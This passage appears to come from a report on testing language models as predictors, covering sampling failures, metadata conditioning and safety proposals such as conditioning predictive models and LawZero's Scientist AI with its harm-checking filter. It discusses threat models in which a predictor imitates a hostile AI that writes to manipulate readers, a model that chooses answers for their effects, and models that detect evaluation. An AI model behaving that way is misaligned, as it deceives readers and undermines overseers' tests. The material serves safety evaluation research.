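This profile matters most for simulated surveys, where researchers ask a model to answer as one person at a time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested GPT-4o on 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The pooled answers of 100 personas had an average distance of 0.46 from the real answers. When the model was instead asked once for the percentages, without personas, its estimates had a distance of 0.22. When the researchers asked the same persona a question 50 times, all 50 answers were identical in 57 per cent of cases. Matching the personas to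 each question's real respondents did not help.

In a simpler experiment, the prompt asked for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and GPT-4o chose A in all 200 attempts. With the probabilities swapped, it chose B in all 200. The model therefore responded to the condition, but only by always choosing the more likely option. Correcting this would take a temperature of about 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

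Giving the model a procedure didn't work either. The researchers told it to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and to answer A if the number was below 0.7. It followed this rule every time, but its numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always answered A. Asking for 20 draws in one reply gave nearly perfect proportions. But ten such lists had almost the same order, so the model seems to have written out the distribution rather than drawn from it 20 times.

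The format explains only a small part of the failure. Adding 20 examples to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's average distance from 0.52 to 0.50. Giving the tuned Qwen2.5-7B a base-style prompt lowered its distance from 0.540 to 0.459, about a quarter of the way back to the base model's 0.20. The same change made almost no difference for OLMo-2 after supervised fine-tuning. By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5 with further pre-training on code sampled slightly better than the base model.

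Sharpening can't explain every case. For a coin that should land on heads 0.5 per cent of the time, Arabi and colleagues found that the small Qwen model gave heads a probability of 67.8 per cent. No temperature can fix this, because changing the temperature doesn't change which side has the higher probability. Across 100 distributions from five families, choosing the best temperature for each one removed only 19 per cent of the typical error.

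They therefore trained the model with a form of reinforcement learning that compares many responses to the same prompt. Scoring the whole group on how well it matches the target doesn't work, because every response gets the same score and the method rewards only differences within the group. They instead gave response $i$, with answer $x_i$, the reward

$$A_i = 2\bigl(q(x_i) - \hat p_{-i}(x_i)\bigr),$$

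where $q(x_i)$ is the answer's target probability (not the model's probability, as elsewhere) and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the share of the other responses that gave the same answer. If "yes" should have a probability of 0.7 but 90 per cent of the other responses say yes, another "yes" earns −0.4 and a "no" earns +0.4.

About an hour of training on one graphics processor lowered the error on the five families by 36 per cent, though none of them had appeared in training. Scores on general knowledge and instruction following hardly changed. Supervised training on the same distributions lowered the error by 31 per cent, but it also lowered the score on MMLU by 10 points and on instruction following by 23.

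In a separate run, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on urns of coloured balls and on national survey answers, with the correct percentages in the prompt. The error fell from 0.31 to 0.11 on new prompts that left out the percentages, where the model had to work them out from details such as the respondent's country. The model must have had or learned some knowledge of these distributions that it was not using when it sampled.

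Such a recovery can be misleading. Training on a single distribution lowered the error on the five unseen families by 33 per cent, more than the 24 per cent from training on 80 distributions with the same style of prompt. But this model's answers did not change with the number in the prompt that set the shape of the distribution, so it did well only when that number was close to the one used in training. A tester should therefore check that a retrained model's answers change correctly when the condition changes.

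The word "state" also covers two abilities: naming a distribution and its parameters, and writing out the probability of each outcome. The small Qwen model named the distribution and its parameters correctly 90 to 100 per cent of the time for five families, but the question usually contained the parameters. When it had to write out the probabilities, they were typically as far from the target as its samples were. Part of this model's problem may be that it can't work out the probabilities. GPT-4o's survey results are better evidence of a gap between knowing and sampling, because the prompt did not contain the answers.

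### Good perplexity but little response to metadata

A weak response to a label can be correct, so the tester should first check how much the label helps the strongest available model on the openings of the same articles.

If the label does help the strong model, the tester can replace the newspaper's name with a description, such as "a paper that usually supports new taxes". A model that responds to the description but not to the name can condition on a paper's views, but doesn't connect those views with that paper. The tester can then put three labelled editorials in the prompt to see whether the model can learn the connection from context. If the model responds to neither the description nor the examples, it is more likely to have a problem with conditioning itself.

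Retraining can then show whether the model lacks information about how A and B differ, or has it but doesn't use the labels. The tester trains the model briefly on labelled articles from other newspapers. If the model then responds correctly to the names of A and B, it had already learned how they differ, since the new training contained nothing about either.

### A good match on average but not for each group

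Sharpening can hide differences between groups or exaggerate them. Suppose 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another would say yes. A model that always gives each group's most common answer says yes for both, so the 30-point difference disappears. If the true figures are 55 and 45 per cent, the same model says yes for one group and no for the other, which turns a 10-point difference into a 100-point one. But sharpening never reverses a difference, so a model that ranks the groups in the wrong order must have another fault.

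In the survey experiment with GPT-4o, the researchers compared the difference between Democratic and Republican personas with the difference between real Democrats and Republicans on 25 questions. The two differences had the same direction on 16 of them. The researchers then varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt, so that the same persona no longer always gave the same answer. The direction now matched on 19, and the correlation between the model's differences and the real ones rose from 0.57 to 0.68. The average distance for the whole population, measured on all 100 questions, fell from 0.46 to 0.36.

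This suggests that the model had some information about the two parties that its fixed answers did not show. The evidence is thin, because with 25 questions the 95 per cent interval around a correlation of 0.57 runs from 0.23 to 0.79. Varying the prompt also left the direction wrong on six questions. Chance may explain some of these errors, because a party could have as few as ten answers to a question.

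GPT-4o's percentages for the whole population were more accurate, but that request mentioned no groups, so they don't show whether the model has learned how the parties differ. Asking for each party's percentages separately would show this.

### Whether the model chooses outputs for their effects

A mixed profile might instead mean that the model is no longer a predictor and chooses its answers partly for their effects, predicting well only when that serves its aims. Post-training does select responses for their effect on raters, but the finished model doesn't necessarily consider effects when it answers. Training may just have given it fixed habits.

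A question with a settled answer, such as how many of paper A's editorials supported the tax last year, can help distinguish the two explanations. In one version of the prompt, a high estimate will lead the reader to cancel a project, and in another a low estimate will. A predictor should give the same estimate both times. A model that chooses answers for their effects should shift its estimate towards the answer whose result it favours, and reverse the shift when the tester swaps the consequences. Sharpening, a changed prior, a format fault or lost information could also make the estimate wrong, but there is no reason to expect those errors to follow the consequences.

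The test question has to have a settled answer, because a published forecast can change a future event and a good predictor would allow for that. The tester also needs to rule out two other explanations. A model imitating an official with a stake in the project might bias its estimate as the official would, so the tester should also run the test on the base model. A tuned model may also tend to agree with the user, so the prompt should not reveal which result the user wants.

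The results on random numbers come closest to fitting this stronger reading. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* compares them with a conjecture by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka that people avoid the ends of a range because they want their choice to look spontaneous. Tuned models avoid the ends too, so they may be choosing numbers for how they will look. But a model that had only copied human habits from its training data would also avoid the ends, and this explanation could not be checked because the post-training data are not public.

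None of the five studies in this section varied the consequences of an answer, so they neither support the stronger reading nor rule it out. The ordinary causes fit their results well enough. A mixed profile would also be a poor way to detect a model that changes its answers only when they affect its goals, because such a model could do well on all five measures in an ordinary test, where its answers have no such effect.

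## Checking the measures against safety uses of predictive models

A developer who has scored a model on all five measures still has to decide whether it is good enough for a particular job. The scores help with that decision only to the extent that they predict success at the job, which is called their criterion validity. A score can predict success or fail to, whether or not the five measures reflect a single property. Three proposals in AI safety research use language models as predictors, and each needs a different kind of accuracy. Simulated surveys are a fourth use and the easiest to check.

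### Predicting research that nobody has written

Hubinger and colleagues propose using a predictor to speed up alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The user writes the opening of a document that would probably exist only if researchers had made progress, and the model predicts the rest. An earlier essay, *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, explains that this might be safer than building a system to achieve a goal, because conditioning favours likely outcomes over extreme ones. If the prompt calls for a lot of paperclips, a predictor describes someone buying them from a shop, whereas a system that maximised paperclips might do something drastic.

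In a small demonstration, Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution existed. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), it wrote a report presented as a solution. They could not tell whether the report was the model's best attempt.

Asking for better research is also risky, because the more impressive the research in the prompt, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. They compare this to chess, where an exceptionally strong game must have come from exceptional human players in 1990 but almost certainly came from a computer by 2022. If the AI that wrote the research is hostile and writes to manipulate its readers, even a rough prediction of its text could be dangerous.

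The argument follows from Bayes' rule. Let $m$ be the probability, according to the model, that a dangerous AI already exists and could fake whatever the prompt describes. Let $h$ be the probability that people would produce the document if no such AI existed. If the AI would always fake it, then

$$P(\text{dangerous AI} \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{m}{m + (1-m)h}.$$

With an illustrative $m$ of 1 in 1,000, the results are:

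| Chance that people would write it | Chance that a dangerous AI is behind it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

The danger therefore dominates when the condition's probability is below $m$. If the AI would fake only a tenth of such documents, the threshold falls to $m/10$.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies. A user could add a condition that makes advanced AI less likely, such as a disaster that destroys the chip factories. This lowers the chance that somebody builds a dangerous AI later, but does nothing about one that already exists. Training only on old text would lower $m$ itself, but would leave out much of the available data.

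Another remedy is to divide the research into parts and predict them separately. With the same $m$, a condition with a probability of 1 in 100 carries a 9 per cent risk. If the user feeds the result back in and asks for another equally unlikely step, the joint probability falls to 1 in 10,000 and the risk rises to 91 per cent. Separate runs avoid this increase, but if the risks are independent, about one run in 11 will still go wrong.

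This use therefore depends on the model responding correctly to rare conditions, which perplexity on ordinary text hardly measures. If a kind of header appears on 1 document in 10,000 and the model loses an extra 0.5 nats per token on those documents, its average log loss rises by only 0.00005 nats per token. Calibration also matters, because a user deciding whether to use a condition has to know how likely the model considers it. Diversity matters less, since one good research paper would be enough.

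### Asking explicit questions about a text

In *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, Abram Demski proposes training a model on text with explicit labels and queries. The model would receive some data and a query, such as "infer the date" or "infer the text", and return an answer. This extends the labelled pre-training described earlier and would let researchers test whether the model's answers are consistent with each other.

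Inversion is the first of these tests. If a model has learned how often each of the two newspapers says yes to the tax (0.9 for A and 0.1 for B), then Bayes' rule also fixes its answer to the reverse question. Given an editorial that says yes, the probability that it came from A is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9.$$

A model that answers 0.6 is inconsistent, but the test doesn't show which of its two answers is wrong. Passing the test doesn't prove that a model is accurate either. A label-blind model that answers 0.5 to both questions is consistent, and so is one that mistakes each paper for the other.

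A reader of the essay objected that some queries can't be inverted. The date 10 January 2026 determines that the day is a Saturday and the moon is in its last quarter, but nobody could recover the date from those two facts. Bayes' rule doesn't require a model to recover the date, and a consistent model would spread its probability over all the Saturdays with that phase of the moon, about two a year.

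Composition tests whether a chain of queries gives the same distribution as the equivalent single query. Asking for someone's father and then for that man's father should give the same answers as asking for the paternal grandfather. Paraphrase invariance requires "father" and "male parent" to give the same answers. Demski also wants a model to infer nothing from which labels the user has supplied. If most training texts with author labels are academic papers, naming a blogger as the author might wrongly produce academic prose.

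*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) reports a test close to inversion on base models from five families. In one item, the model assigned odds to whether the speaker's favourite author was William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, before and after the speaker mentioned a preference for "social observers". The test compared the change in the model's log odds with the change that Bayes' rule required, given the probability the model assigned to the remark when the speaker was a fan of each author.

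The correlation between the two changes ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen model with 14.8 billion parameters. The models' probabilities also changed too little, typically by 30 to 48 per cent of the required amount. Noise in the estimated probabilities could explain some of this shortfall, because it flattens the slope that gives these percentages. The study included no post-trained models.

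Coherence tests can be used even where nobody knows the correct answers, but they have to accompany measures of accuracy. Demski's proposal needs a model that correctly predicts text from labels and labels from text, including when labels are combined. Its answers about who wrote a text and when must be calibrated, and the text it generates must have the correct variety. Demski suggests training on tasks such as drawing baby names from a given year at their real frequencies.

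### A predictor that returns only probabilities

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which the research organisation LawZero is developing. Its predictor takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the predictor returns 0.05.

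Before training, a sorting step separates facts from claims. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and mathematical proofs count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as something somebody said, with the source and date. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The predictor has to estimate separately whether that is true, and it is trained to treat a claim's truth as one possible explanation of why somebody made it.

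Training must also never reward a prediction for its effects. LawZero compares the problem to a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. To avoid this, training uses a fixed set of past data.

A separate program checks each answer before releasing it. It uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the chance of a harm that the designers have specified, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the program withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, the predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that a recipe for a toxin would work and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the program withholds it.

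Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define a dangerous predictor as one that would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than an agreed amount despite this check. They prove that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R.$$

Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training loss. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the most by which training can multiply the share in any group. If $R$ is one in a million and $C$ is 100, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000. If $C$ is a million, the bound is 1 and gives no protection.

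The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the case for safety rests on both numbers being small, and nobody can compute either one directly at present. The wider argument also assumes that:

- training contains no signal that favours a predictor because of the effects of its answers;
- nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer the result;
- an ideal predictor behind the same check would stay within the agreed limit on harm;
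- with enough data and computation, the predictor learns what factual statements mean and approaches the right probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, harm would require a check on a mental-health chatbot to fail at 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

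They present this figure only as an illustration, and it depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. A predictor that wrongly considered one kind of advice harmless might make most of the errors at once. If a single misunderstanding were enough, and 1 per cent of predictors had it, the share would be close to 0.01. They argue that such broad errors would tend to increase the loss, but that may not help, because $R$ is the worst case over all the loss levels found among the initial predictors.

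Even if the assumptions hold, the guarantee is relative to what an ideal reasoner could conclude from the data, which may be missing a hazard. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between predictors. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one component to combine with independent verification and operational controls.

This use needs calibration most of all, particularly at low probabilities. Suppose the predictor assigns a 0.1 per cent risk of harm to each of a set of answers, and 1 per cent of them lead to harm. The expected calibration error on these answers is only 0.9 percentage points, which would normally count as excellent, but the true risk is ten times the stated one. The predictor must also distinguish dangerous answers from safe ones, which calibration alone doesn't ensure. It doesn't need varied text because it outputs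 a number, but the design also includes a component that must propose varied explanations.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a further test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If a model follows Bayes' rule on data whose order doesn't matter, imagining one more observation should not change its prediction on average. If such a model gives heads a probability of 0.6 and would raise this to 0.62 after a head, it must lower it to 0.57 after a tail. According to the paper, Falck and colleagues found in 2024 that language models failed this test in simple artificial experiments.

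### Simulated respondents

A researcher who simulates a survey can check the result by asking real people the same questions. The answers have to match for each group, not only for the whole population, because *SimBench* found that models did worse on specific groups.

A researcher who only needs percentages doesn't need diverse outputs, because the model can state the percentages directly. But if simulated people are to hold a discussion or fill in long questionnaires, the model has to generate a realistic variety of people, and each person's answers have to be consistent with each other.

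The four uses therefore call for different scores:

| Use | Most important | Less important |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting unwritten research | Response to rare conditions, and calibration about who wrote a text | Average perplexity, diversity |
| Explicit queries | Use of labels in both directions and in combination | Perplexity on unlabelled text |
| Scientist AI | Calibration at low probabilities, and separating safe from dangerous answers | Diversity of text |
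| Simulated respondents | Match within each group, with realistic variation if the model generates individuals | Calibration of stated confidence |

### Testing whether a score predicts success

These needs come from reasoning about each use, and the reasoning could be wrong. A developer can check it in four steps:

1. Choose one use and decide what counts as success.
2. Build versions of it that have known answers.
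3. Score a range of models on the measures beforehand, with different texts and questions.
4. Test whether the scores predict success better than model size and general ability do.

Known answers can come from documents published after the training data ended, from survey groups whose answers the developer has kept out of training, or from artificial worlds with known rules. Hubinger and colleagues suggest editing an electromagnetism textbook so that space has seven dimensions. The electric field of a point charge should then weaken with the sixth power of distance instead of the square. A model that still gives the square is repeating the original textbook instead of applying the changed condition.

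In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) carried out much of this procedure for forecasting. They applied ten checks to the forecasts of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One tested whether the probability of event P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, equalled the probability of both. They then compared inconsistency with the Brier score on events that took place after the models' training data ended, using 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 derived from news articles.

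Inconsistency on the conditional check had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The error rate on college-level questions from MMLU had weaker correlations with the Brier score, 0.55 and 0.38. But not every check was useful. Inconsistency on the simplest one, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, had a correlation of 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions.

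The checks may differ in their correlations because some are easier for a poor forecaster to pass. A forecaster who answered 50 per cent to every question would pass seven of the ten. On the news questions, the three checks this forecaster would fail had the highest correlations by the researchers' main measure. The pattern is weaker on the platform questions, where one of the three had a correlation of only 0.20.

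Paleka and colleagues also adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to make them more consistent. The forecasts scored better on the consistency checks used to adjust them, but did not reliably become more accurate. A score that predicts success among existing models may therefore stop predicting it once developers optimise for the score.

They did not test whether consistency still predicted accuracy among models of equal general ability. The usual way to do this is with a partial correlation. If $r_{SM}$ is the correlation between success and the measure, and $G$ is general ability, then

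$$r_{SM \cdot G} = \frac{r_{SM} - r_{SG}\,r_{MG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SG}^2)(1-r_{MG}^2)}}.$$

This matters most for measures that correlate strongly with model size. In the study by Imran and colleagues, coherence correlated 0.906 with log parameter count. If success at some use correlated 0.7 with size, coherence would have to correlate more than $0.906 \times 0.7 = 0.63$ with success to add anything beyond size.

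### A worked example

The first proposal is the hardest to check with real documents, because it involves research that doesn't exist. A developer could test it with an invented archive of engineering reports, in which saboteurs take the place of the dangerous AI. Each report has a year between 1900 and 2000 and a grade from 1 to 4 for the quality of its results. Saboteurs write 0.1 per cent of the reports after 1950 and none before. Each of their reports contains one false instruction, to open a valve that must stay shut, and a program can detect this instruction.

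Careful authors rarely get a high grade, while saboteurs claim every grade equally often. Bayes' rule gives the right answers for the years after 1950:

| Grade | Share of careful authors' reports | Correct share of sabotaged reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 0.99% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 71% |

Before using the archive, the developer scores 60 post-trained models on the five measures with real news articles and surveys. The metadata test includes outlets and dates that rarely appear in training data. The developer also records each model's size and general ability.

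Next, the developer trains every model on a million reports and a plain description of the rules. The training data leaves out all grade 4 reports from before 1950, to create a condition that the models have never seen but whose correct answer follows from the rules. Because this training might repair a model's conditioning, the developer repeats the five measures afterwards.

For the main test, each model writes 400 reports labelled with grade 4 and a year after 1950, and 400 labelled with grade 4 and an earlier year. The correct share of sabotaged reports is 71 per cent in the first set and zero in the second. A model that ignores both labels will produce almost no sabotaged reports in either set. A model that uses the grade but ignores the year will produce about 71 per cent in both. The two models have the same average error, about 36 percentage points, so the developer should report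 the result for each set as well as the average.

Suppose that success, meaning a low average error, correlates 0.7 with general ability. Perplexity (scored so that higher is better) and the use of rare labels both correlate 0.6 with success, but perplexity correlates 0.8 with general ability and the use of rare labels only 0.3. The partial correlations with success, controlling for general ability, are then 0.09 for perplexity and 0.57 for the use of rare labels. If the 60 models were independent, the 95 per cent intervals would be −0.17 to 0.34 and 0.37 to 0.72. In this invented example, perplexity adds little or nothing to general ability as a predictor of success, and the use of rare labels adds a lot.

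Because some of the models are related, the developer finally fits a prediction of success on half of the model families and tests it on the other half. If adding the use of rare labels to size and general ability better predicts the errors in the second half, the label score has criterion validity for this task. If not, the developer has no reason to use it when choosing a model for it.

### When a more faithful predictor is more dangerous

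The archive also shows that a better score doesn't always mean safer output. For a grade 4 report from after 1950, the ideal predictor writes sabotage 71 per cent of the time, while a model that ignores the labels almost never does. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a better predictor is more likely to infer a dangerous author where one is probable, and is better at imitating that author.

But less faithful models are not reliably safer. If sharpening squared the odds between careful authors and saboteurs, the share of sabotage would fall from 2.5 to 0.06 per cent at grade 3 but rise from 71 to 86 per cent at grade 4. The model that ignores labels avoids sabotage only because asking for a better report doesn't change its output, which also makes it useless for getting one.

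Faithfulness also lets a user steer away from the danger. Adding an early year lowers the ideal predictor's share of sabotaged reports to zero, but has no effect on a model that ignores the year. The user can also limit the risk by asking for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying progressively less likely conditions and stopping when the results no longer improve. But at grade 3, a hundred reports would still include two or three sabotaged ones on average, and Hubinger and colleagues mostly assume that reading even one text by a hostile superintelligence would be fatal.

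They reply that doing without the model is also risky, because somebody else might build a dangerous AI before people finish the research unaided. Conditioning can be the better choice if the model assigns a probability well below 50 per cent that such an AI already exists.

Scientist AI avoids part of the problem by estimating whether a statement is true instead of continuing a text as its author would. With this approach, a more faithful predictor would be better at warning that a report was probably sabotaged. But someone has to supply the report, and the evidence in the training data limits how accurate the warning can be.

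The danger therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a high conditioning score can't serve as a safety rating. A developer would need to know both that the model responds correctly and that the correct response is safe for people to read.

### What known answers cannot settle

Some conditions have never occurred, so there are no frequencies to compare with the model's predictions. We can check predictions about the news of 2030 once that year comes, but we will never have research from a world in which AI development stopped in 2020. An artificial world has correct answers even for events that never happened in it, but only because its author wrote down all the rules.

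A model might also treat a prompt as an instruction rather than as evidence about the world. If it took "grade 4" as a request for good work, it would write careful reports regardless of who usually claims that grade. We can use the archive to check for this with its own headers, but not with a header such as "Alignment Forum, 2050", because no real text has that header. Hubinger and colleagues warn that an unlikely enough prompt might lead even a good predictor to conclude that the text is a prompt and predict how a person would continue writing it.

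Researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether newspaper articles were authentic, looking for signs of how it interprets future dates. It often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, and it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 but accepted the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. They concluded only tentatively that the model treated text from the future as fiction.

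Finally, a model that behaves well on questions with known answers may not behave well in real use. Bengio and colleagues note similarly that, for their own bound, a search that finds many dangerous predictors can disprove the claim that they are rare, but a search that finds none doesn't prove it. Better conditioning could even make the tests less informative. Imran and colleagues point out that models which update well on subtle evidence may also detect when someone is evaluating them, and a model that can identify a newspaper from a few sentences might just as easily detect that an archive is invented.
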